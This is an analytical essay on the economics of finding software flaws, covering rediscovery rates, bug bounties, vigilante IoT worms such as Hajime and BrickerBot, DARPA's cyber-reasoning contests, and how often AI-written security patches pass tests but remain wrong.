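None of these studies measures p, the chance that a criminal finds the flaw. Ozment's study and the one by Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws, which criminals don't do. RAND counted flaws that became public, so its figures would be the same if an enemy government had found half of BUSBY's flaws and kept them secret. Ablon calls the overlap between such private collections "a big unknown".

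In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. According to Herr and colleagues, the tools included five serious flaws, and someone else had already discovered and used one of them. That is a rate of 20%, but the sample is small and the leakers chose it.

### What the rates mean for the decision

Suppose that a flaw in a popular control-room program would lead to $1 million of damage in public attacks after a patch comes out, and that if criminals found it first, their secret attacks would do another $5 million. Rescorla would have chosen figures much less favorable to the case for reporting.

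The published estimates differ enough to reverse the decision. At RAND's yearly rate of 5.7%, keeping quiet has an expected cost of 0.057 × $6 million, or $342,000. That is less than the $1 million cost of reporting, so keeping quiet is better. At the Android rate of 21.9%, the expected cost of keeping quiet rises to about $1.3 million, and reporting is better.

The table shows how expensive secret attacks would have to be, relative to public ones, for reporting to pay off at each rate.

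| Source of the rate | Rediscovery rate | Secret attacks must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon, 90 days | 0.87% | 114 times the public ones |
| Ablon, one year | 5.7% | 16.5 times |
| Ozment, while Microsoft prepared a patch | 7.7% | 12 times |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 6.9 times |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times |
| Ablon, 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times |

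The last row matters most for infrastructure because industrial equipment can run for decades, which gives criminals a long time to find a flaw that nobody has reported. RAND's data also undermine Rescorla's claim that secrets leak within about a month. The flaws in BUSBY's collection had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and a quarter were expected to stay secret for more than nine and a half. BUSBY may have been unusually discreet, and a criminal who attacked thousands of companies would presumably attract attention sooner, but a government that wanted to get into a few power companies would behave more like BUSBY.

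Faster patching can matter as much as the rediscovery rate. If owners installed the patch quickly enough to cut the damage from public attacks from $1 million to $250,000, reporting would be better even at RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate, because keeping quiet would cost about $299,000. So searching for flaws can be a good idea for browsers, which mostly update themselves, but a bad one for hospital equipment that goes unpatched for over a year.

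Governments face a similar choice. When an American agency finds a flaw it could use for spying, officials weigh whether to tell the vendor in a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Lawfare's commentary on RAND's study, officials acting in good faith would rarely choose to share if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough. Herr and colleagues found higher rates of rediscovery and thought these should make officials reconsider.

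*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, points out that the value of a report depends on whether an attacker would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. If another researcher would have reported the flaw next week, finding it today gains only a week. Rescorla deliberately left this out. He assumed that every rediscoverer is a criminal because he wanted to give reporting the benefit of the doubt.

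### Does old software run out of flaws?

Rescorla's other claim, that searching for flaws hardly reduces the number that remain, depended on a database that often recorded the wrong age for a flaw. Ozment and Schechter tested the claim with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and traced each flaw back through the source code to the version that introduced it.

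The study covered 140 flaws that people had reported over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end. But finding half of them took at least 2.6 years, in a system whose developers cared more about security than most.

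A fall in reports can also mean that people have stopped looking, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching or how skilled they were. But a later paper by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, reached a similar conclusion. It extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become more secure. It also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

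This is encouraging for old code that nobody changes, which describes a lot of the software in utilities. At the end of the OpenBSD study, 61% of the code was the same as at the beginning. Code that doesn't change has a fixed number of flaws, and each fix permanently removes one from the machines that get it. New code adds more flaws. In a comment on Schneier's 2024 post about AI and vulnerabilities, Marcelo Rinesi argued that AI might make this worse, because it lets untrained or hurried teams ship far more code with far less review. Software could then become less secure even if individual lines of code improved.

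### When both sides search harder

The argument so far is based on a fixed amount of searching for flaws, but AI increases that amount for everyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the extra effort can favour attack at first and defence later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them, and the defender's fixes reach every machine immediately. The attacker can then use only the flaws he has found and the defender has missed.

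| Share of flaws each side finds | Found by the attacker | Still usable after the defender's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | About 1 |

When attackers and defenders both go from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50%, attackers gain, because most of the flaws they find are still unknown to defenders. Beyond 50%, further improvement on both sides hurts attackers, because defenders have usually found the same flaws, and eventually almost none are left to find.

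A single flaw that the defender missed may be enough to break in, and even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has a 63% chance of having at least one such flaw. The calculation also assumes instant patching and a fixed stock of flaws, both unrealistic. If half the machines never get the patches, an attacker who has found 99 flaws can use all of them on those machines, and more searching only helps the attacker.

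Keith Levkoff, who works for a maker of home-theatre equipment, described the early stage well in another comment on Schneier's post. He imagined an AI tool that gives both the police and burglars a constantly updated list of every unlocked door and window in a neighbourhood. He thought the burglars would benefit far more, at least at first. The police would have to get every door locked to stop a burglar who needs only one.

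The result also depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. In the 50% row, if they search independently, the defender finds 25 of the attacker's 50 flaws, which leaves the attacker with 25. If both used the same AI model and the defender found 45 of them, the attacker would have five left.

There are good reasons to expect attackers and defenders to find more of the same flaws when they use AI. Ozment listed similar tools first among the reasons people rediscover flaws, ahead of small programs, new kinds of flaw and newly released products. Herr and colleagues made the same point about fuzzers, programs that feed junk data into software until it crashes. Anyone can run an open-source fuzzer, so it can find the same flaw for a defender and a criminal. The same is true of freely available AI models, although they are less predictable than fuzzers and people give them different instructions.

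There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger probably come mostly from other defenders. Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for flaws found with AI that is comparable to the older rates, or a rate for rediscovery by criminals.

More overlap would raise p and so strengthen the case for searching first, but it would also shorten the time available for repairs. Most of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues saw came within a month, and that was before AI could do this work. If criminals with similar models find a flaw within days, a defender who has known about it for a week but hasn't installed the patch has gained very little.

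### What a bounty buys

Companies have tried to find flaws before criminals do by offering bug bounties, which usually pay only the first person to report each flaw. A bounty hunter therefore has to consider how long a search will take, how likely it is to find a valid flaw, and whether somebody else will report it first.

Many hunters therefore find the same easy flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, gave Herr and colleagues its figures on duplicates. The rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws, and 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. An experienced hunter can avoid this competition by going to a new programme, where nobody has yet reported the obvious flaws. Ablon saw a related pattern among BUSBY's exploit developers, who tended to produce more exploits early on, perhaps because they started with the easy ones.

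These incentives do not lead bounty hunters to test water utilities' control systems. Anyone can download a browser and test it at home, but industrial equipment is expensive, the vendor may not offer a bounty, and testing someone else's pumps is dangerous and probably illegal. This is one argument for the government-funded infrastructure bounty that Thacker proposes.

Vendors that offer bounties also compete with other buyers. Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers are almost always willing to pay more than the software's vendor, sometimes a great deal more. In 2017, when they were writing, the broker Zerodium was advertising multi-million-dollar payments for flaws in software like Apple's iOS. A vendor can still attract people who want to stay within the law, want public credit or don't know any criminals. It will have more trouble attracting someone who has found a very valuable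 flaw and only cares about money.

RAND's summary, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), reports that the price of a private exploit depends mostly on its value to buyers and its scarcity, and little on labour. So AI will make exploits cheap if it makes them plentiful, but not just by reducing the work. Lower prices would reduce the temptation to sell exploits to criminals instead of vendors, but would also let poorer criminals buy them.

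The more basic limitation is that a hunter earns the bounty once the vendor confirms the flaw, whether or not anyone ever installs a patch. Levkoff said that for manufacturers, fixing a bug, testing the fix and making sure that nothing else has broken often costs more than finding it. In Rescorla's terms, a bounty increases the number of flaws that become public but does nothing to reduce the damage from public attacks. This is fine for a browser that updates itself within days. But if a pump controller has to wait a year for its patch, the bounty may have created a year of extra risk.

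Bounties also tend to pay according to a flaw's severity, which is only part of its importance. *Taking Stock* suggests that when two flaws are equally severe, the vendor should first patch the one in the software with the higher rediscovery rate. Of the 287 flaws of high or critical severity recorded in Android in 2016, Google should expect other people to find about 17 at a rediscovery rate of 6%, and about 63 at a rate of 21.9%.

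### Reports written with AI

For most of the history of bug bounties, writing a plausible report took some skill, so vendors could assume that most people who sent one had found something worth reading about. AI now lets people write plausible reports without that skill. Before the flood of AI-written reports, curl's maintainers had to read fewer than seven reports to find a real flaw. By the time they closed their bounty, they had to read more than 20, about three times as many.

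But AI also lets beginners find real flaws. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) is a reporter's diary of trying to find one with two free AI models. Greg Otto, who describes himself as better with words than code, got the idea from an OpenAI executive's comments about AI agents. He produced a valid report after six hours of work.

He used Google's Gemini to help choose a target. He ruled out abandoned software, where a flaw would hardly matter, and versions of Linux, which thousands of experts had already examined. Gemini suggested add-ons for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, especially those that manage files. He chose one with more than 40,000 active installations. He also used Gemini to learn what to look for in its code and to explain the terms as he worked.

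The flaw he found could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a site. Otto reported it to a company that handles such reports. The company validated the flaw within 24 hours, and it received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The article's summary calls the flaw critical, but Otto doubted that it would become one of the year's famous ones.

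We can't tell from one success how often beginners succeed, and someone who found nothing in six hours would be less likely to publish a diary. Still, this diary suggests that beginners with AI will not spread evenly across the world's software. If Gemini gives other people the advice it gave Otto, many of them will search the same file-management add-ons. They would file many duplicate reports and leave the software in substations and hospitals unexamined.

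It also means that better AI will not solve the maintainers' problem. They only have to read a worthless report, but they also have to fix the flaw described in a valid one, and more reports will be valid as the models improve. A programme can refuse reports that don't come with a working demonstration, or have a third party check them first, as happened with Otto's. Both measures reduce the work of sorting reports but leave the repairs to the same people.

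Closing a bounty, as curl did, removes the incentive to submit worthless reports, but also some of the incentive to report real flaws. It doesn't affect people who were never going to report what they found. Otto concluded that thousands of others were discovering they could do what he had done, and that some of them "mean harm".

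## Strangers who repaired or disabled home devices, 2014 to 2018

Many home routers and cameras never get a patch, even when people report their flaws. Between 2014 and 2018, several people who had found ways into such devices broke in instead of reporting the flaws. They tried to secure the devices or, in one case, to disable them.

Benevolent worms returned with these devices because they were easy to enter and nobody looked after them. Many left the factory with a well-known default password and with Telnet, a remote login service, open to the whole internet. In *Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet*, Kelly, Pitropakis and colleagues (2020) attacked four IoT (internet of things) devices, meaning everyday objects with a network connection, using a malicious worm called Mirai. The devices had their default settings, and three became infected. Cao, Guan and colleagues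 (2017), in *Hey, you, keep away from my device*, note that the devices Mirai infects typically can't update their firmware, the software built into them. Owners rarely notice an infection because a hijacked camera, for example, usually keeps working.

Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025). Attackers used the devices to flood targets such as Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic. Most of the people who suffered didn't own the devices, so the owners had little reason to fix them, and strangers had some reason to fix them instead.

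### Wifatch

In November 2014 a researcher known as l00t_myself found a strange program on his home router. Computerworld reports that he dismissed it for its "stupid coding bugs" and counted over 13,000 other infected devices. Symantec (2015), which named the program Linux.Wifatch and watched its network for months, estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of devices.

Wifatch got into devices mostly through weak passwords. It removed other malicious programs and shut down Telnet, leaving a message there with instructions for the owner to change the password and update the firmware. It set one make of video recorder to restart every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch couldn't protect these recorders properly, and that the restarts would at least clear out any malware that had got in.

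Symantec saw no attacks and found no code for launching any. It did find back doors that would let the authors do more or less anything. Using them required a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Wifatch's creators, who called themselves the White Team, replied with a list of questions and answers. They said they had written it for learning, for fun and for everyone's security, and conceded that to be truly ethical they should have asked owners first. They promised not to do evil things with the devices, but added that the promise was no help because somebody could steal the key or find a bug. Their answer to whether owners should trust them was "Of course not, you should secure your device." They also published the source code, though Schick (2015) relays a report that they held some of it back, probably to keep it from criminals.

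Resetting a device removed Wifatch but left the device open to the next infection. There is little record of what owners thought of Wifatch, probably because few knew it was there. They would see its message only if they tried to log in through Telnet, and people who know how to do that are less likely to have kept the default password.

### Hajime

Researchers discovered Hajime in October 2016, the month of the attack on Dyn. It tried the same passwords as Mirai, plus two more, so the two worms competed for the same devices. About every ten minutes it displayed a signed message from its author: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." (A white hat is a well-meaning hacker.)

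Symantec confirmed that Hajime made devices more secure by blocking four network services that worms like Mirai were known to exploit. But its author kept a back door and could send new modules to every infected device, so he would have a massive botnet if he changed his mind.

Estimates of Hajime's size vary a lot. In April 2017, Symantec put it in the tens of thousands. The same month, Kaspersky, another antivirus company, counted 297,499 devices that it had lured into contacting a decoy, according to Computerworld's *Next-gen IoT botnet Hajime nearly 300K strong* (2017). Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, scanned the network every 16 minutes for four months and found a peak of about 95,000 active devices. Kaspersky's figure is higher partly because it is a running total, which includes devices that had since dropped out. The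 peak came after March 2018, when Hajime's author added a way into routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik, using an exploit from a leak of CIA hacking tools. The number of active devices doubled almost immediately.

Herwig and colleagues found that a typical Hajime infection lasted about five hours, which they took as a sign that people often restart these devices. Hajime's changes existed only in temporary memory, so a restart brought back the default password and the open Telnet service. Symantec compared this to the film *Groundhog Day*, because Mirai could infect a device one day, Hajime after the next restart, and then some other worm. A lasting repair would need new firmware, which installs differently on each kind of device and sometimes only by hand. Welchia could download a patch from Microsoft, but Hajime could protect a device only by occupying it, so it had to keep scanning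 the internet to get back in before a malicious worm did.

Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, still found Hajime on about 14,300 devices a day between July 2022 and February 2023, although its author had not updated it since 2018. That number was falling by only about a dozen a day. They also tracked Mozi, a malicious botnet of similar size, and over eight months found at most 611 cases in which one might have taken a device from the other. They think this is because the two mostly exploit different flaws. If so, many of the devices Hajime infected may never have been at risk from Mozi.

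Researchers have not seen Hajime attack anyone, but people dealing with such infections couldn't count on that. In *RouterOS making unaccounted outbound winbox connections*, a discussion on MikroTik's forum, a network operator reported a worm, quite possibly Hajime, on what might be a few hundred routers. He didn't know what it was or how it got in, and he worried that if he reinstalled the software on all of them, they would be reinfected.

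### BrickerBot

In April 2017 the security company Radware detected 1,895 attempts in four days to permanently disable, or "brick", devices (Bonderud, 2017). The program responsible, BrickerBot, overwrote a device's storage with random data.

Its author, who called himself the Janit0r or the Doctor, said in an interview that he had not set out to destroy anything. According to Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, he had written 84 routines to secure devices, then realised that some devices were too badly designed to protect. His "Plan B" for those was to erase them. Bleeping Computer's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* reports that when he retired in December, he claimed to have bricked more than 10 million devices. Nobody seems to have checked either that figure or the two million. Radware's count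 shows that the attacks were real, but not how many succeeded or how many there were worldwide.

The author defended the project by arguing that insecure devices endanger everyone else. He said a car or power tool with a safety feature that failed nine times out of ten would be taken off the market immediately, and that after the attacks of 2016 nobody could deny that these devices were dangerous too. He called the project "Internet Chemotherapy", comparing it to a harsh treatment for a serious disease. He also hoped to pressure manufacturers into making better products. Gizmodo's *This Hacker Is My New Hero* was sympathetic to him.

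He had a point about the danger to others, and a dead camera cannot join a botnet, even after a restart. But neither of his comparisons fits. When a dangerous car comes off the market, the manufacturer normally bears much of the cost. BrickerBot left the cost with the customer, who might even buy another device from the same company. A chemotherapy patient agrees to the treatment and is the person it is meant to save. The plan to pressure manufacturers also depended on customers knowing why their devices had died, but a device with erased storage can't display an explanation, so most customers would probably assume it had broken on its own.

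Hackaday's *BrickerBot Takes Down Your IoT Devices Permanently* (2017) points out that a skilled owner could revive a bricked device by reloading its firmware, but that people with this skill weren't the ones using default passwords. A reader added that for equipment more than two years old, the only firmware available would be unsupported and full of known flaws. A restored device could therefore be as vulnerable as before.

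Customers with secure devices could suffer too if their internet provider went down. BrickerBot's author listed outages he had caused at providers in a farewell message left on hundreds of hacked routers, according to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*. He also published BrickerBot's code, which reportedly contained at least one zero-day, so criminals could use it. *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (nyoshimizu, 2018) quotes him as saying he had never worked in networking or information security. He also suggested that shrinking the botnets might have made manufacturers complacent, in which case one of his aims had undermined the other.

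### The MikroTik volunteer

In April 2018 MikroTik quickly patched a flaw that let attackers download a router's usernames and passwords, but many owners didn't install the patch. By October more than 420,000 MikroTik routers showed signs of infection with cryptocurrency-mining scripts, according to ZDNet's *A mysterious grey-hat is patching people's outdated MikroTik routers*.

The grey hat of the title was a Russian speaker who gave his name as Alexey and said he was a server administrator. He claimed to have entered over 100,000 unpatched routers and added firewall rules that blocked access from outside the owner's network. He left a note on each router explaining the flaw and giving the address of a chat channel for questions.

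Only about 50 people got in touch, or one for every 2,000 routers. A few thanked him, but most were outraged. They are a poor sample of the owners, because angry people are more likely to write and most of the others probably never saw the note.

Technically, this was the best repair of the four. Firewall rules are saved in a router's settings, so they should survive a restart, and an owner can delete them. They could also keep out an attacker who had already stolen the password, which the patch alone does not do. The risk from stolen passwords turned out to matter in 2021, when a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, mostly MikroTik routers, carried out a record-breaking attack on the Russian company Yandex. According to Cybersecurity Help, MikroTik said these were the routers that attackers had compromised in 2018. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of them had Alexey's rules.

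But a rule that blocks intruders also blocks administrators who work remotely. One of ZDNet's sources confirmed that Alexey had changed some internet providers' routers, which are often in apartment buildings or on street poles. A provider that was locked out might have to send a technician. Other intruders only left warnings. One planted text files on computers behind ASUS routers in 2014, and another renamed tens of thousands of routers to "HACKED" and similar messages in 2018. A warning changes less than a new rule does, but it only helps if the owner sees it.

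### Trust, mistakes and blame

Wifatch, Hajime and Alexey did better than Welchia. Their repairs apparently worked, at least for a while, and there are few reports of damage. Owners still had no good way to know what the intruder wanted. Hajime's signature proved that a message came from its author but not that he was telling the truth, and a criminal planning to use a botnet later would also have behaved well for months. Hajime hid its files and processes, which looks suspicious, though it may only have been hiding from rival worms. Publishing the code, as the White Team did, helps less than it seems to when a back door lets the intruder add more.

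Mistakes were easy to undo only when the repair was temporary. A restart removed Hajime and its protection, while BrickerBot's changes were permanent, including any it made to the wrong device. Correcting a mistake also depended on someone noticing it. Hajime's author fixed several bugs after researchers published them, and Symantec worried that these reports had given him free quality assurance, but nobody has been fixing Hajime since 2018.

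Owners also could not hold anyone liable. Butler went to prison for the repairs he made in 1998, but a customer whose router had been permanently disabled knew the person responsible only by a nickname. Governments that later removed malware from private routers at least had a court's approval and a named applicant.

Several academics have tried to design a "white" worm without these problems. De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues (2017), in *AntibIoTic*, proposed one that would warn the owner first and change the password or firmware only if the owner did nothing. They had not built it, and admitted that it would be illegal in several countries, that owners would have to trust it blindly and that somebody could hijack it. Cao and colleagues built a prototype that avoids the consent problem because the customer agrees to restart the device at a set time, and the manufacturer's worm then gets in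 before Mirai can. The manufacturer has to keep running the service, because it must reinstall the worm whenever it loses contact with the device. Yamaguchi (2020), in *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets*, gave a version of Hajime a limited lifespan so that it would not linger. In his simulations, a short lifespan left fewer worms behind, but unless the worm was good at displacing Mirai, its effectiveness depended on how long it lived. *Botnet Defense System* describes a later simulation in which white worms wiped out the malicious ones and then fell to under 1% of devices, but only if they were infectious enough.

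Manufacturers can provide much of this protection before they sell a device. ThaiCERT's *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting new flaws in MikroTik routers in September 2026, but that home users who had kept the default firewall were safe. That firewall blocks outside access to the router's controls, much as Alexey's rules did. It does not protect older, neglected routers of other makes. In April 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used known flaws in old routers to steal Microsoft Office login tokens from users on more than 18,000 networks.

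## Machines that find and patch flaws in competition, 2016 to 2025

The people who repaired strangers' routers wrote each repair by hand, for flaws somebody already understood. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted programs that could find and patch unknown flaws without human help. It ran two contests for these programs, called cyber-reasoning systems, one from 2014 to 2016 and one from 2023 to 2025. Both took place on computers that nobody depended on, so the systems could attack and repair them without an owner's consent.

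### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven systems competed in the final of the first contest, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted 96 rounds and about nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Each system defended its own server while attacking its rivals' servers. The servers ran custom programs that nobody had analysed before, DARPA (2016) reports. The programs ran on a simplified operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request, according to Tufts University notes on the contest. Some of the programs recreated famous flaws. Six of the seven systems patched the flaw that the Slammer worm had used, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

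The scoring penalised patches that slowed a program down or broke part of it. For each program in each round, a system earned

availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program lost features or used too many resources. Security was 1 if a rival could exploit the program and 2 otherwise. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and rose when the system exploited the same program on its rivals' servers. This version of the formula comes from fuzyll's *the only winning move* (2016), an analysis of the contest's data. Shellphish, one of the finalists, later confirmed it.

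Under these rules a correct patch could lose points. Suppose a system has found a flaw in one of its own programs and has not exploited any rival. If it leaves the program alone, it earns 200 points when no rival exploits the flaw and 100 when one does. If it installs a patch that closes the flaw, it earns 200 multiplied by the program's availability afterwards. Let a be that availability and p the chance that a rival would have exploited the flaw. Patching raises the expected score only if

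200a > 200 − 100p, or a > 1 − p/2

If the chance of attack is 10%, a patch that reduces availability by more than 5% is a mistake, even if it removes the flaw completely. As in Rescorla's argument about disclosure, the value of the patch depends on whether anyone would have exploited the flaw.

ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company, won the $2 million first prize with a system called Mayhem. Mayhem scored 270,042 of a possible 568,800 points, although it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. fuzyll calculated that a system that did nothing throughout would have scored 258,500 and come third.

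The likely reason, judging by the round-by-round scores, is that an untouched server lost few points, while systems that kept changing their programs often lost availability. From round 26 onwards, rivals never exploited more than four programs in a round, out of the usual 15. Computerworld reported that one finalist, Rubeus, slowed down after issuing a patch. In one round Rubeus earned only 744 points when doing nothing would have earned 2,800, though that may have had another cause. fuzyll warned that the total for the idle system could be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched servers might have worked on an unpatched one.

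The organisers of DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city, then invited Mayhem to play against human teams. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said any finish except last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams at times. It improved quickly over the next few years and the Defense Department now uses it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*.

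### The AI Cyber Challenge

For its second contest, DARPA worked with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. The organisers replaced the custom programs with copies of real open-source projects, such as the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, and planted flaws in them. Planting the flaws gave the judges a list of right answers and made it less likely that the fixes were already in a language model's training data.

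The systems no longer attacked one another. A typical finalist used fuzzers and language models. The models wrote small scripts to generate inputs that would almost never arise at random, such as a valid PDF with an unusual form inside. When an input crashed the program, the system kept it as proof of the flaw. A model then worked out the cause and wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program with the patch, replayed the crashing input and usually ran the project's own tests. If any step failed, the model tried again.

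*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, measured how much the models had added. Ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 flaws planted for the final, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven finalists each found seven to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

Systems earned up to two points for proving a flaw and up to six for patching it. They could also earn a point for judging whether a bug report was valid, and up to seven for correctly linking a flaw, its patch and any report about it. They lost points for wrong links, and late submissions earned as little as half the points. The penalty for inaccuracy was mild. A system lost about 6% of its points on a project if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong.

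Nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal in August 2024. According to DARPA (2024), they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found one real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database program. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final a year later.

The seven systems in the final ran for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They patched 68% of all the planted flaws, up from 25% in the semifinal, and 80% of those they found. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

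The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Maintainers independently found and patched one at about the same time. Teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Together, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure overstates what one system would cost, because seven teams worked on the same flaws.

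Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Its system, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points, and the runner-up scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Two strong systems declined partway through the competition, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A third ran out of memory and stopped working after submitting more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Several of the researchers had competed for Team Atlanta, but others came from rival teams and from the organisers.

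| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2014–2016 | 2023–2025 |
| Software | Custom programs, without source code | Real open-source projects with planted flaws |
| Main techniques | Fuzzing and mathematical analysis of program paths | The same, plus language models |
| Length of final | About nine hours | About 143 hours |
| Attacks on rivals | Yes | No |
| Test of a patch | Rivals' attacks, and checks of speed and function | Crashing inputs from all the teams, and checks of function |
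| Where the patch went | Onto the system's own contest server | To the judges |
| Winner | Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | Atlantis (Team Atlanta) |

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A false fix is a patch that stops the test case but leaves the flaw in place or breaks something the program is supposed to do. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a false fix for a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a command comes with 15 or more values, one part of mruby is supposed to pack them into a bundle for another part to open. A wrong number in the first part sometimes kept it from making the bundle, but the second part tried to open one anyway, read the wrong memory and crashed.

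The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check to the second part, where the crash had happened. The check stopped the original crash, but closely related commands still crashed, and some inputs produced wrong answers without a crash to reveal the problem.

Replaying the crashing input cannot catch a patch like this, and the project's own tests often miss it too. Researchers have therefore read patches by hand or tested them with many more inputs. Zhang and colleagues reviewed patches from the contest's finalists and from two general-purpose agents. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won the contest, tried ten combinations of agents and newer models on the same 63 flaws and read all 630 patches. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) covers a smaller sample of Linux kernel patches written by an older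 model. Shen and colleagues built a harder test with 213 tasks.

| Who wrote the patches | Source | Share that passed the basic checks but were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with a model from early 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 38% |
| A simple research agent with the same model | Zhang and colleagues | 46% |
| The top two finalists, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 16% and 21% |
| Best combination, February 2026 | Team Atlanta | About 20% |
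| Weakest combination, February 2026 | Team Atlanta | About 40% |
| GPT-4o, on the Linux kernel | *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* | 45%, and another 23% only helped |
| Top three of 11 agents, September 2026 | Shen and colleagues | About half |

The last row reflects a harder test, not a decline in agents' ability during 2026. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies somewhere other than where the program crashes, because agents tend to patch the place where they see the crash. The best three agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when the only check was the original crashing input, 75% to 82% when the researchers added more crashing inputs, and about half when they also checked that the program still behaved normally. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks, and larger budgets didn't help.

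Agents improved quickly on the same set of flaws. Claude Code correctly patched 33 of 63 flaws from the contest with an early-2025 model. A year later, the best combination of agent and model patched about 45, although Team Atlanta ran each combination only once. Two papers on specialised systems report higher scores on a larger set of 92 flaws from the contest: 77 fixed in *Prism* (2026) and 84 in *PatchIsland*. Prism's success rate was lower, at 13 out of 21, when the crash did not directly show where the fix was needed.

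Some of this success may come from memory. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches for older, public flaws closely resembled the developers' original patches. An agent that remembers a fix is still useful to a utility that has not installed it, but its score on old flaws overstates how well it would patch new ones, the kind a preemptive search is meant to find.

The most negative assessment is *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of a research lab at the password company 1Password. They asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws from spring 2026, in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. They excluded attempts in which a model had looked up the official patch, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing the program's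 behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. An interview with Hoodlet about the research is titled *Half of the AI patches don't work* (Bressers, 2026).

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add flaws or hide them than to fix them. That conclusion is too broad to draw from six flaws, which they picked partly because the official patches were complicated, and models did much of the grading. But a flaw in a program that runs a substation could easily be as complicated as these, and the study shows that a model can fail on such flaws while producing a patch that looks finished.

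### Which mistakes matter

A patch that fails its tests wastes some computing time, but a false fix is worse because the owner stops worrying about the flaw. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that only 24.8% of model-written patches were fully correct. More than half failed on both security and function, so reasonable tests would have rejected them. The paper describes the 10.3% that worked normally but left the program insecure as the most dangerous.

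Team Atlanta sorted its 145 false fixes by what had gone wrong, counting some under more than one heading. The most common problem, found in 55, was that the patch changed the program's normal behavior. In 38, the agent treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a section of memory when the real problem was a miscalculated size. In 28, it found the right problem but added too weak a check. Several agents also trusted a length given in a network message, although an attacker could set that length to anything.

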